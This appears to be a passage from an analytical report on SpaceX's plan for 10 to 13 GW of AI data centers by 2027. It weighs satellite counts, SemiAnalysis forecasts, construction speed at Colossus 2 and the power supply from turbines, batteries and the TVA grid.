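Much of the public evidence comes from satellite and aerial images. In images of the power plant in Southaven, SemiAnalysis counted 27 turbines in February 2026, with a capacity of about 495 MW, and 69 in July, with more than 1.2 GW. Analysts can estimate a plant's capacity from images because manufacturers publish the rating of each turbine model. Images also show how quickly buildings and outdoor cooling equipment go up, but not how many racks are inside a building or whether the computers work.

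In early November, The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) described SpaceX's application to Texas regulators for 35 gas turbines near the Port of Brownsville, with a total capacity of about 748 MW. SpaceX had entered an industry code for data processing on the form, which strongly suggests that the turbines were for a data center. SpaceX may still build less than it applied for, or nothing.

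SemiAnalysis also collects reports from the supply chain. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it told clients on June 23, six weeks before Musk spoke publicly about 10 GW, that an order for 5 to 10 GW of additional capacity in 2027 was circulating among suppliers. Such reports can give early warning of a plan, but suppliers may be hearing about an inquiry or an option rather than a firm order, and the range in this report was wide.

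For power, SemiAnalysis tracks the turbines, engines and fuel cells available each quarter from more than 30 suppliers. That supply limits how much on-site generation the whole industry can install. SpaceX's share is uncertain because other data center builders want the same machines.

At least one other firm, Cleanview, has confirmed part of SemiAnalysis's account with similar methods. Cleanview tracks data centers and power projects and also sells its data. Thomas (2026), writing for Cleanview in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, used satellite images to show that SpaceX had begun installing turbines outside Brownsville before the state issued a permit in mid-November.

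### What the November figures add up to

On November 3, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported 3.6 GW under construction, more than 9 GW of capacity "identified", and more than 8 GW of power under Musk's control. They called the 13 GW target "possible", a weaker claim than in August, when SemiAnalysis described SpaceX as on track for about 10 GW.

The 9 GW of sites that SemiAnalysis found is less than the 13 GW target, and the free text doesn't make clear whether it includes data centers that were already running. If it does, almost 4 GW of the target has no known site. If the 9 GW is all new, adding it to the 1.7 GW that SpaceX had at the end of September leaves a gap of a little over 2 GW. SpaceX may have sites that SemiAnalysis hasn't found, and the firm may find more before the deadline.

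At most 40% of the identified capacity was under construction in early November. By Thomas's figures, on-site gas plants for data centers in Texas have permits for about 24 GW, but only about 3 GW is running or under construction. The rest is waiting for a developer or customer to go ahead. SpaceX is probably more likely than most to use its permits, because it has often started work before everything was in place.

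If SpaceX finished everything under construction in November and filled it with GPUs, its total would be at most 5.3 GW. It would still need 7.7 GW from projects it hadn't started, or about 16 more buildings the size of MiniHard. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the construction time for the latest buildings at four to five months each. At that speed, SpaceX could start the last building in July 2027 and finish construction by the end of the year. It would have to start nearly two buildings a month from November 2026 to July 2027, and it would also need time to install the computers.

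The power figures also leave a gap, with 8 GW of power for 9 GW of data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SpaceX now builds so quickly that it often finds the power for a site after construction has begun. The shortfall is probably larger than 1 GW, because the 9 GW probably covers only the computers, which would need 10.8 GW at a PUE of 1.2. Even with no spare generators, 8 GW of power would be enough for only about 6.7 GW of computers.

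### Starbase

The best-documented new site is at Starbase, SpaceX's headquarters and Starship launch site on the coast of South Texas. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect two data centers there, totaling well over 1 GW. They say their firm told clients on September 14 about more than 2 GW of new sites at Starbase and Colossus 2, before any of the new data halls had started going up.

The project became widely known on November 10, when Garcia (2026), in *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase*, reported that the city of Starbase would hold a hearing on a possible tax break. The site covers 444 acres, and the planned $24 billion is for the first phase only, according to Edwards (2026), in *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center*. Brownsville had removed the land from its city limits earlier in the year at SpaceX's request, according to Ardary (2026), in *SpaceX plans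 $24 billion data center*. In mid-November, Cameron County commissioners voted 3–2 against negotiating a separate county tax break, which makes the project more expensive but doesn't stop it.

Texas has approved the 35 turbines, and SpaceX plans to replace them later with eight larger ones totaling about 708 MW, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克想把AI送上太空，却先在地球上打起了环保“算盘* (2026). With 20% overhead, the first set could power about 0.6 GW of computers. SemiAnalysis assumes that a gigawatt costs $50 billion, so the $24 billion budget would pay for about half a gigawatt if it includes the chips.

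On November 13, SpaceX applied to install a much larger power supply at the same site, consisting of 4.3 GW of fuel cells. These make electricity from natural gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Walton (2026), in *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*, describes them as the power supply for the $24 billion data center, though they would be far too large for its first phase. Сизов (2026), in *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією*, describes a separate purpose, which is to power a data center called Starmind, filled with chips that SpaceX is designing for its satellites. Starmind would train AI models that would later run on the same kind of chips in orbit.

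The fuel cells could make the total at Starbase far larger than SemiAnalysis's public estimate, but they are unlikely to add much by the end of 2027. Сизов reports that their maker, Bloom Energy, expects to be producing 4 to 5 GW a year by then, about twice its present rate. If production rises steadily, Bloom will make less than 4 GW in 2027, so it couldn't supply the whole project that year even if it sold to nobody else. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (2026) notes that the application isn't a contract with Bloom. SpaceX also might not count its own chips toward the target, since its capacity figures cover only GPUs.

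The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* calls Starbase a "massive 10 gigawatt site". Even with the fuel cells, the applications made public so far cover only about 5 GW. The state has approved about 0.75 GW of that.

### TeraFab

SpaceX may also build a data center in Grimes County, Texas, at TeraFab, a chip factory it is planning with Tesla. Park reported for the news site Forkast that the factory will stand on the site of the former Gibbons Creek coal-fired power station. The factory's first phase will cost $16.8 billion, and the companies plan to build gas-fired power plants for it, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX and Tesla plan their own natural gas power plants*. Fortune reported in August that Texas has given SpaceX a $30 million grant toward the project.

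Knuhtsen and colleagues think TeraFab "will likely also have a datacenter" and that SpaceX will rent it to other companies. Their public evidence is a recording of SpaceX representatives talking to county officials. They describe TeraFab as more than 10 GW, but that figure refers to the chip factory. The free part of their article doesn't give a size or opening date for the data center, so there is little public reason to count on it for 2027.

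### SemiAnalysis's record on SpaceX

SemiAnalysis has followed Musk's data centers closely, and its main prediction about Colossus 2 was right. In September 2025 it called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt data center, though the site then had only a fraction of that capacity. SpaceX's reported figures, minus about 0.3 GW for Colossus 1, imply that Colossus 2 had about 1.1 GW of installed computers by the end of June 2026, but not whether it was the first site to reach a gigawatt. The firm also expected on-site gas turbines to work at this scale when, by its own account, others were calling them a "science experiment".

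Its timing was less accurate. In the same article, SemiAnalysis expected xAI to have the site "fully training large scale models" in early 2026. By the same subtraction, Colossus 2 had about 0.7 GW at the end of March, enough for very large training runs but well short of a gigawatt. SemiAnalysis also predicted that xAI would have more capacity in a single training cluster than Meta or Anthropic by the third quarter of 2025. That forecast was about buildings ready to receive GPUs, so SpaceX's later counts of installed GPUs don't show whether it was correct.

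The firm has sometimes been too cautious. In August it expected SpaceX to have "only" 2 GW at the end of 2026. SpaceX expected the same until it raised its forecast in October.

MiniHard shows how a correct forecast about buildings can overstate computing capacity. SemiAnalysis expected the building to reach 450 to 500 MW by about August, and in November Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that SpaceX had finished construction in about five months. But SpaceX's nameplate capacity rose by only about 0.3 GW across all its sites in the third quarter. Unless SpaceX had installed many of MiniHard's GPUs before July, part of the building was still empty at the end of September. The same thing could happen on a larger scale in December 2027, with SemiAnalysis counting 13 GW of finished data centers while SpaceX reports much less.

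Some of the successes that the firm cites are hard to check, because it sent its June and September notes only to clients. It also chooses which old predictions to mention. Both articles advertise the databases behind them, and a bold forecast that comes true helps sell those databases. In the November article, the firm writes that subscribers "knew all of this before anyone else". But clients who invest on the basis of its data would notice if it invented buildings or turbines, so its counts of what is already on the ground deserve more trust than its forecast of what SpaceX will finish in 2027.

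### How one firm became "analysts"

Much of the press coverage that calls the target realistic relies on SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware put "analysts say target is realistic" in its November headline, but the only analysts it cites for this are SemiAnalysis's. The article calls the firm "Semiaccurate", the name of an unrelated technology site. It is also more cautious than its headline, saying the plan is doable "if the stars align".

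In August, Wang (2026), an enthusiastic technology blogger, went further in *Semianalysis Shows SpaceX Has Everything for 10 GW 2027 AI Data Center*. Wang wrote that SemiAnalysis "confirms" that SpaceX has the resources for 10 GW and that only execution remains in question. SemiAnalysis had said it believed this, which is a forecast. Neither article adds independent evidence that SpaceX will succeed.

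### Other forecasts

Morgan Stanley expected much slower growth. According to Wang's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*, its analyst Adam Jonas projected in July 2026 that SpaceX would have about 8 GW in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030. Jonas also assumed 2 GW at the end of 2026. If the 8 GW is for the end of 2028, steady growth would bring SpaceX to about 5 GW at the end of 2027. That would be an increase of about 3 GW during the year, well under half of Musk's 10 GW target.

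| Forecast | Made in | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | July 2026 | About 8 GW in 2028 |
| SemiAnalysis | August 2026 | About 10 GW by the end of 2027 |
| Musk | October 2026 | At least 13 GW by the end of 2027 |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | November 2026 | About 13 GW by the end of 2027 is "possible" |

Jonas made his projection before Musk announced either target. He may have raised it since, but it is still useful as a view of SpaceX's prospects that those targets hadn't influenced. Wang called 8 GW "very doable" in 2028–2030, so even an admirer of the company expected less in July than Musk promised three months later. By late August, after reading SemiAnalysis, Wang had accepted 10 GW for 2027.

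Knuhtsen and colleagues say that after the August article they received "a lot of pushback from folks calling it impossible". They don't name the critics or give their reasons in the free portion of the text. They answer that less than three months later SpaceX already had 3.6 GW under construction, more than twice its installed capacity at the end of September. This is good evidence against the view that SpaceX couldn't build on several sites at once. But a critic who accepted that SpaceX could reach 5 GW and doubted that it could reach 10 GW by the end of 2027 would have no reason to change their mind.

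## Colossus 2 and the speed of construction

To meet its 2027 target, SpaceX would have to build about ten times as fast as it did at Colossus 2 in the past year. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which tracks the site mainly from satellite images, puts the site's IT power at 239 MW in October 2025. A later version of the page, quoted in Winer's *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (2026), says it had reached 1,246 MW by October 28, 2026. The site therefore grew by about 82 MW a month, while the 2027 target requires 833 MW a month. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in the world, ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW.

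### How quickly the Memphis buildings went up

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory on 217 acres, according to CoStar's *Musk's rocket firm buys flagship Memphis data center for AI projects*. Tom's Hardware's *xAI Colossus supercomputer with 100K H100 GPUs comes online* quotes Musk's announcement that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online there in 122 days "from start to finish". SemiAnalysis says xAI built about 300 MW in those 122 days, but xAI reached that capacity only after more than doubling the number of GPUs. The site now has 230,000 GPUs, and if each draws an average of 1.3 kilowatts, the first 100,000 drew about 130 MW, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure.

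xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse for Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025, along with 100 acres next to it. By August 22 the site had 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of computers, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. They wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. But they were counting cooling equipment, and some of the turbines meant to power the site still weren't fully connected in early September. Epoch AI estimates that the first cluster, with about 110,000 GB200s drawing 210 MW, started running around October 19, about seven and a half months after xAI bought the warehouse.

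Winer reports that SpaceX's prospectus gives a much shorter time for the same cluster, 91 days. Ninety-one days before October 19 is July 20, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention a Musk post showing racks in the building in July. SpaceX probably started counting when the racks arrived, which leaves out more than four months of earlier work. It compares the 91 days with an "industry benchmark" of about two years for a new 100 MW data center, a period that presumably includes constructing the building.

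The next building, MiniHard, is the largest so far. SpaceX began raising its walls in March 2026. The roof was half finished in mid-June, and in August Epoch AI expected SpaceX to complete the building in late February 2027. SpaceX beat that forecast by about four months, since Epoch AI counted three buildings in operation on October 28. But Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site had risen by only 300 MW since June, so MiniHard had probably reached no more than two-thirds of the 450 to 500 MW that SemiAnalysis expected.

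| Project | Capacity | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase | About 130 MW | 4 months | "Start to finish", by Musk's account |
| Colossus 2, first phase | About 200 MW | 6 months | Buying the warehouse to installing the cooling |
| Colossus 2, first phase | About 210 MW | 7.5 months | Buying the warehouse to running the computers |
| MiniHard | 450–500 MW | 5 months | First walls to finished building |
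| MiniHard | About 300 MW | Up to 8 months | First walls to running the computers |

All of these are fast, but SpaceX's lead is smaller when measured over a whole site. The large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt 16 to 20 months after crews began clearing land in February 2025, which is toward the fast end of that range.

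### Refitting a warehouse and building on empty land

For Colossus 1 and the first two buildings at Colossus 2, xAI refitted large industrial buildings that already had foundations, walls, a roof and road access, adding electrical equipment, cooling and computers. On empty land, a builder first has to level the ground, pour foundations, put up a steel frame and bring in water and gas. According to SemiAnalysis, MiniHard was SpaceX's first data center built on empty land.

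In a new building, engineers can plan the layout around the racks, then use the same drawings and order the same parts for the next one. In a converted warehouse, they have to fit the cooling pipes and power cables around columns and doors placed to suit pallets and forklifts.

SpaceX will probably need mostly new buildings in 2027, because few empty warehouses are big enough and have spare land and a gas pipeline nearby. SemiAnalysis considers further refits an option and thinks SpaceX can now build faster than it built MiniHard because it has some experience. A faster time is plausible, but MiniHard was built beside a working data center, with crews, suppliers and a power plant already in the area. At a new site, SpaceX would have to arrange all of these from scratch. It would also have to clear the land and lay foundations, which the five-month figure excludes because it counts from the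 start of work on the walls.

Some of the speed may also come from starting construction before all the permits are in place. Mississippi regulators allege that SpaceX built data centers in the state without the right permits, and by late October the company was in settlement talks with them (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues*).

### Gun Range, SPAM and the end of 2026

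SpaceX planned to open two more buildings at Colossus 2 before the end of the year. It aimed to open Gun Range, just south of the state line in Mississippi, in late November, and SPAM, meant for running AI models rather than training them, in December. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported that Musk had announced in late October two more data centers at the Southaven site, probably these two.

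Gun Range appears to be the building described in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026). On September 1, Southaven's aldermen approved the design of a "data storage warehouse" of about 660,000 square feet, across the road from SpaceX's power plant. The city had used the 51-acre plot for police and fire training, which would explain the name. In exchange, SpaceX gave the city 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new facilities. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against the design, complained that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished."

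Knuhtsen and colleagues expect construction of Gun Range to take about four months, a month less than MiniHard. If Gun Range was among the new sites where no data hall had begun to rise by September 14, four months of construction would end in mid-January. SpaceX could then have met the November target only by building much faster or by opening part of the building first. SPAM may be easier to open in stages. A small group of GPUs can answer a user's request without the rest of the cluster, so a building that runs models can start operating with its first few rows of racks.

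Musk has given a matching schedule for the chips. On September 25 he wrote that Colossus 2 had 550,000 GPUs (110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s), according to 卜 in *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍*. Another 220,000 GB300s would start running the following week, 220,000 more in November and, if all went well, a last 220,000 by late December, for a total of 1.21 million.

MiniHard has room for only one batch of 220,000 GPUs, not all 660,000 new ones, as Jin (2026) reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска*. SpaceX's figures for earlier clusters work out at about 2 kilowatts per GB300, so one batch would need about 440 MW, while all 660,000 would draw 1.3 GW, nearly three times MiniHard's capacity. The November and December batches were probably for Gun Range and SPAM.

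At the same 2 kilowatts each, 1.21 million GPUs would draw about 2.4 GW. This matches ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026), in which Colossus 2 grows from 0.4 GW in January to 2.4 GW by the end of the year. ServerNews calls these figures the site's power supply. They may instead refer to the computers, since Knuhtsen and colleagues compare data centers when they describe the 2 GW increase as adding nearly two Stargate Abilenes.

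By early December, the two refitted buildings and MiniHard were known to be running at Colossus 2. No one had publicly confirmed that Gun Range or SPAM had opened. On December 6, replying to a post that gave Epoch AI's estimate of 1,246 MW, Musk said the site would be at about double that within about 30 days. Winer points out that Musk didn't say which buildings would come online. Doubling the estimate gives about 2.5 GW, so Musk still expected roughly everything on his September schedule to come online, no more than a week or two late.

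The work may have been further behind than that. Musk's schedule called for 770,000 GPUs to be running by early October. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's computing power on October 28 corresponds to about 580,000, if Epoch AI was still converting between computing power and GPUs as it did in August. Epoch AI relies largely on the cooling equipment it can see, and could have missed some of it.

SpaceX needs the December batch to reach its company-wide target of 2.5 to 3 GW for the end of 2026. Colossus 1 and 2 together would have about 2.7 GW with that batch, but only about 2.3 GW without it. SpaceX could still meet the target if the last racks were installed but switched off.

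### Why a finished building is not yet computing capacity

ServerNews warned in November that the new buildings at Colossus 2, which had gone up quickly on bare land, might not contain GPUs. Filling a building the size of MiniHard takes about 3,300 racks if each holds 72 GPUs and draws 144 kilowatts. Before the racks arrive, crews install transformers, switchgear, batteries and cooling pipes. They then must flush the pipes, because construction dirt can block the narrow channels that carry liquid past the chips.

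Engineers switch on the power in stages and check that the backup systems take over when a supply fails. Technicians connect each rack to electricity, coolant and the network, which takes many thousands of cables in a building this size. Finally, they run the GPUs at full load for long enough to find the faulty ones. In a training cluster, one bad GPU or cable can hold up thousands of other GPUs waiting for results, so a cluster can be 99% complete and still not work properly.

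At Colossus 1, xAI started training 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Capacity Media's *Musk to double xAI’s Colossus cluster to 200K GPUs*. The first cluster at Colossus 2 took about three months from its first racks to operation, going by the dates above. Its newer, liquid-cooled systems and unfinished power supply could both have slowed it down.

SpaceX's count of installed GPUs has also been higher than Epoch AI's estimates of what is working. The table shows SpaceX's reported totals minus about 0.3 GW for Colossus 1.

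| SpaceX's figure for Colossus 2 | Epoch AI's nearest estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 GW at the end of 2025 | 0.24 GW on January 13, 2026 |
| 0.7 GW at the end of March 2026 | 0.49 GW on April 6 |
| 1.1 GW at the end of June | 0.95 GW on June 15 |
| 1.4 GW at the end of September | 1.25 GW on October 28 |

Rounding in SpaceX's figures and Epoch AI's caution could explain some of the difference, but SpaceX's figure is higher every time. SpaceX reported about half a gigawatt for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI didn't see that much in operation until April. A similar delay at the end of 2027 would matter far more, because SpaceX plans to install an average of about 2.5 GW per quarter that year.

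SpaceX may also have decided to spend longer on testing. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reported in September 2026 that Musk had put a team of rocket engineers in charge of the data centers. The team is putting reliability before speed by adding more backup power and cooling and testing buildings more thoroughly before they go live, according to a summary of the report on the market news site Live Terminal. Musk raised the 2027 target the following month, so he evidently didn't expect the change to slow construction much. It could save time if fewer clusters need repairs after they open. But most of the record that SemiAnalysis relies on predates the change.

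### How many buildings 10 GW needs

At 450 to 500 MW each, 10 GW would fill 20 to 22 buildings the size of MiniHard. Spread evenly over 2027, that means finishing one roughly every 17 days. The number under construction at any time is the number finished per month multiplied by the months each one takes:

20 to 22 buildings ÷ 12 months × 5 months = 8 to 9 buildings at once

The answer depends heavily on how long each building takes. MiniHard took at most eight months to get its first computers running.

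| Time per building | Under way at once | Latest start for completion in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as planned for Gun Range | About 7 | End of August |
| 5 months, as for MiniHard's construction | 8 to 9 | End of July |
| 8 months, including the first computers | 13 to 15 | End of April |

If SpaceX built at a steady pace and each building took five months, it would need eight or nine already under way on January 1. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported 3.6 GW under construction in early November, the equivalent of seven or eight MiniHards, which is about that many. But some of that capacity was for 2026. If it included the 0.8 to 1.3 GW that SpaceX planned to add in the last quarter of 2026, only 2.3 to 2.8 GW was left for 2027, or five to six buildings.

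SpaceX could start slowly and catch up. If it finished nothing in the first three months of 2027, it would need 11 or 12 buildings under way at once for the rest of the year. It could also put up larger buildings, which would reduce the number of roofs and foundations but not the number of racks to connect and test.

Projects are easier to build in parallel when they are close together. At Colossus 2, several buildings can share managers, cranes, parts inventories and a power plant, and a crew that finishes the foundations of one building can move on to the next. SpaceX has shown that it can run two or three projects at once in one metropolitan area. For 2027 it would need to run about three times as many, some of them in Texas, hundreds of miles from Memphis. Delays are also likely to affect several projects at once, because they would all be waiting for the same models of transformer, pump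 and GPU.

### Finding the workers

In early October, SpaceX offered employees an extra 20% of base pay to spend six weeks at the Memphis or Southaven sites, according to an internal email that Business Insider obtained and EconoTimes summarized. SpaceX would also cover travel, and volunteers could earn bonuses tied to the program's success. The company wanted people in good standing, preferably with more than a year at SpaceX. Construction experience was helpful but not required, and applicants didn't already have to be managers.

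That last detail suggests SpaceX was short of people to supervise and coordinate the work, since a volunteer without a trade couldn't do much of the wiring or pipe fitting. Six weeks from early October would end in the second half of November, about when SpaceX wanted to open Gun Range. The offer looks like a push to meet the 2026 deadlines, and it makes sense for a couple of busy months. It would be harder to sustain for a whole year at many sites, because each volunteer leaves work on rockets or satellites undone.

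Neither SpaceX nor SemiAnalysis has published an estimate of the workforce needed for 2027. The construction workforce at Colossus 2 reportedly peaked at about 3,000. If those workers were putting up one to three buildings at a time, eight or nine buildings would need between 8,000 and 27,000 people. Many would have to be electricians and pipe fitters, whom Google, Amazon and Microsoft also need for their data centers.

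Even housing for workers seems scarce around Memphis. Knuhtsen and colleagues say SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its sites, partly to house construction workers.

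## Where the electricity would come from

Ten gigawatts of new computers would need about 12 GW of electricity, assuming cooling and other overhead add 20% (a PUE of 1.2). That is nearly ten times the capacity of the permanent gas plant SpaceX has permission to build in Southaven for Colossus 2. The public grid is unlikely to supply much of it by the end of 2027, so SpaceX would have to generate most of it at its own sites.

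### Why a grid connection takes years

When a customer asks for as much electricity as a city uses, the utility's engineers must first check whether the grid can carry the extra load, even if a major line or power station fails. The utility may then have to order transformers, acquire land for new power lines and sometimes add power stations. Each large connection changes how much capacity is left for the next one, so applicants wait in a queue. Developers that rely on the grid plan their buildings around the utility's expected delivery date, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai.

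AI has lengthened the queue for grid connections. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025) cite their firm's earlier forecast that AI data centers in the United States would need over 28 GW by 2026, up from about 3 GW in 2023. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the Memphis sites, puts the wait at more than five years in places such as Virginia.

Delaying one gigawatt of capacity by a year would also cost $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue, based on Cleanview's estimate that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Gaffney reports the estimate in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

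A company that generates its own power next to the data center can avoid waiting for a grid connection, because the electricity never crosses the public grid. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power. The company still needs generators, a gas supply and an air permit, but it can often get all of these sooner than a large grid connection.

### Turbines on trailers and turbines on foundations

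A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. Smaller models fit on truck trailers, and a crew can have one running within days or weeks of its arrival. SpaceX's mobile fleet includes the Solar Titan 130, which produces about 16.5 MW, and GE Vernova's TM2500, a converted jet engine. Larger turbines need foundations and more permanent pipework, so they take longer to install, but they usually produce more electricity from the same amount of gas.

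At Colossus 1, xAI used mobile turbines while it waited for grid power. The site had as many as 35, but by May 2026 only 12 remained, with a capacity of about 198 MW. Cleanview believes that the grid now supplies another 300 MW, because satellite images show a finished second substation. But the images can't show how much power the utility has agreed to send through it. In August 2026, Memphis's city utility was supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined, according to a Memphis Commercial Appeal article cited in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

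### How the Southaven plant grew

Colossus 2 started with almost no grid power. In mid-2025 xAI bought a disused Duke Energy power station in Southaven and began installing rented turbines there. xAI's own power lines carry the electricity to the data centers.

| Date | Turbines | Total capacity | Average per turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 27 | 495 MW | 18 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | About 1.3 GW | 22 MW |
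| July 2026 | 69 | Over 1.2 GW, or about 1.8 GW | 17 or 26 MW |
| Early November 2026 | 89 | About 2.5 GW | 28 MW |

The February count comes from SemiAnalysis, the May count from Cleanview and the November count from ServerNews. For July, SemiAnalysis gives at least 1.2 GW and Gaffney gives 1.775 GW. Gaffney's figure is probably closer to the truth, since the plant already had about 1.3 GW in May and SpaceX had added ten turbines since.

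All 69 turbines at the Southaven site in July were temporary. At the end of that month, SpaceX announced that it would start replacing them with a permanent plant (Memphis Flyer, *SpaceXAI To Begin Removing Temporary Turbines at Southaven Site*, 2026). The company said removing them all would take a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026), and it has removed the first 11 (Daily Memphian, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*). In November, a state board upheld the permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

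The November count of 89 therefore probably includes both temporary and permanent turbines. If all 41 permanent turbines were in place, the other 48 would be temporary. At the July average of 26 MW each, those 48 would bring the total to about 2.5 GW, which matches. But 58 temporary and 31 permanent turbines would produce almost the same total, about 2.4 GW, so it's unclear from the total how much of the permanent plant SpaceX has finished.

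### What the batteries are for

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. If it falls short, voltage and frequency drop, and a swing of 10% can trip breakers and crash electronics, according to a SemiAnalysis article on AI and the grid. On a public grid, the ups and downs of millions of customers largely cancel out, but a data center running on its own turbines has no other customers to offset its swings.

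AI training makes the problem worse. Thousands of GPUs pause at the same moment to exchange results, so a whole cluster's load can fall and rise again within a second. If the software crashes, hundreds of megawatts of demand can disappear at once. Turbines can't change their output that quickly, but batteries can, by charging when demand drops and discharging when it jumps.

Smoothing these swings takes a lot of power but little stored energy. A ten-second swing of 500 MW involves only 1.4 megawatt-hours (MWh), about a third of what one Tesla Megapack battery holds. Colossus 2 has far more storage than that. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports 720 Megapacks in a satellite image from July, and by November ServerNews gave a total of 1,377. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh), which they expected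 to become the largest battery installation in the world. Spread across 1,377 Megapacks, 5.9 GWh is 4.3 MWh each, which is consistent with the roughly 4 to 5 MWh that Tesla's recent models hold.

The extra storage probably relates to the site's grid connection. The batteries could let the site disconnect for four hours when the local power supplier asks, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026), a blog post that draws on Canary Media's article. If the site takes 1.2 GW from the grid, as ServerNews reports, 5.9 GWh could replace that supply for almost five hours, provided the batteries can discharge fast enough. The supplier needs its full capacity only during the hottest and coldest hours of the year, so it can accept a customer that disconnects during those hours without building as many new power stations.

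### The power balance at Colossus 2

In November ServerNews reported that Colossus 2 would be about 300 MW short of electricity, because environmental rules would limit SpaceX's own generation there to 1.24 GW and the grid would supply 1.2 GW.

The 1.24 GW figure holds up. Cleanview lists the turbines that the Mississippi permit covers:

(17 × 16.5 MW) + (16 × 35 MW) + (8 × 50 MW) = 1,240.5 MW

This is the capacity with every turbine running at its full rating. Turbines need repairs, and they produce less in hot weather, when a data center needs the most cooling. With a tenth of the capacity out of service, about 1.1 GW would remain.

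The amount of power coming from the grid is less certain. On November 29 Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the network of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned utility. He said the 500-kilovolt link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA soon publicly confirmed the connection, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026), but it gave no figure in megawatts. The only amount its board is known to have approved is "more than 100 megawatts", in August, Voltgrid News reported.

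Musk's figure is still plausible, because Memphis's utility was already studying connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW for the site in May 2025. The 1.2 GW that ServerNews reported may include the utility's existing supply, some or all of which goes to Colossus 1.

ServerNews doesn't state how much electricity the site needs, but supplies of 2.44 GW and a shortfall of 0.3 GW imply about 2.74 GW. The same article gives a figure of 2.4 GW for the end of 2026. If that figure covers the whole site, there is no shortfall. If it covers only the computers, the site needs about 2.9 GW, assuming that cooling and other overhead add 20% (a PUE of 1.2).

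| Supply | Total | Shortfall if the site needs 2.4 GW | If it needs 2.74 GW | If it needs 2.88 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted turbines and 1.2 GW from the grid | 2.44 GW | None | 0.30 GW | 0.44 GW |
| Permitted turbines and 1 GW from the grid | 2.24 GW | 0.16 GW | 0.50 GW | 0.64 GW |
| Permitted turbines and 0.1 GW from the grid | 1.34 GW | 1.06 GW | 1.40 GW | 1.54 GW |

ServerNews suggests that batteries will probably fill the gap, perhaps with help from other outside sources. Batteries can't fill a lasting gap, because they only store electricity that something else has generated. A constant shortfall of 300 MW adds up to 7.2 GWh a day, so 5.9 GWh of fully charged batteries would cover it for less than 20 hours. The site would then have no spare power to recharge them. Doubling the number of batteries would add only about 20 hours.

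The batteries could help if the shortfall were intermittent. If 2.4 GW of computers averaged 80% of their rated power, the whole site would need about 2.3 GW at a PUE of 1.2, slightly less than the 2.44 GW in ServerNews's balance. The batteries could then cover the shortfall in the busiest hours and recharge in quieter ones.

SpaceX may not face the shortfall right away. If regulators let it keep the remaining temporary turbines until the mid-2027 removal deadline, it will have plenty of generating capacity for the computers it plans to install in 2026. After that, Colossus 2 would depend heavily on the TVA link, and any expansion there would need more power.

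### Generators for another 10 GW

SpaceX would need the 12 GW for 2027 in addition to all this. That would take about 430 turbines of the average size at Southaven, with no spares to cover repairs. SpaceX would have to bring about 1 GW of supply into service every month, four or five times the rate at Southaven, which grew by about 2 GW in the nine months from February to November, or 220 MW a month.

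SpaceX's stated equipment targets are high enough for the plan. In August, the company was aiming for up to 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, with about 15 GW seen as more realistic, according to S&P Global (2026). Even 15 GW could run about 12.5 GW of computers, though with no generators in reserve.

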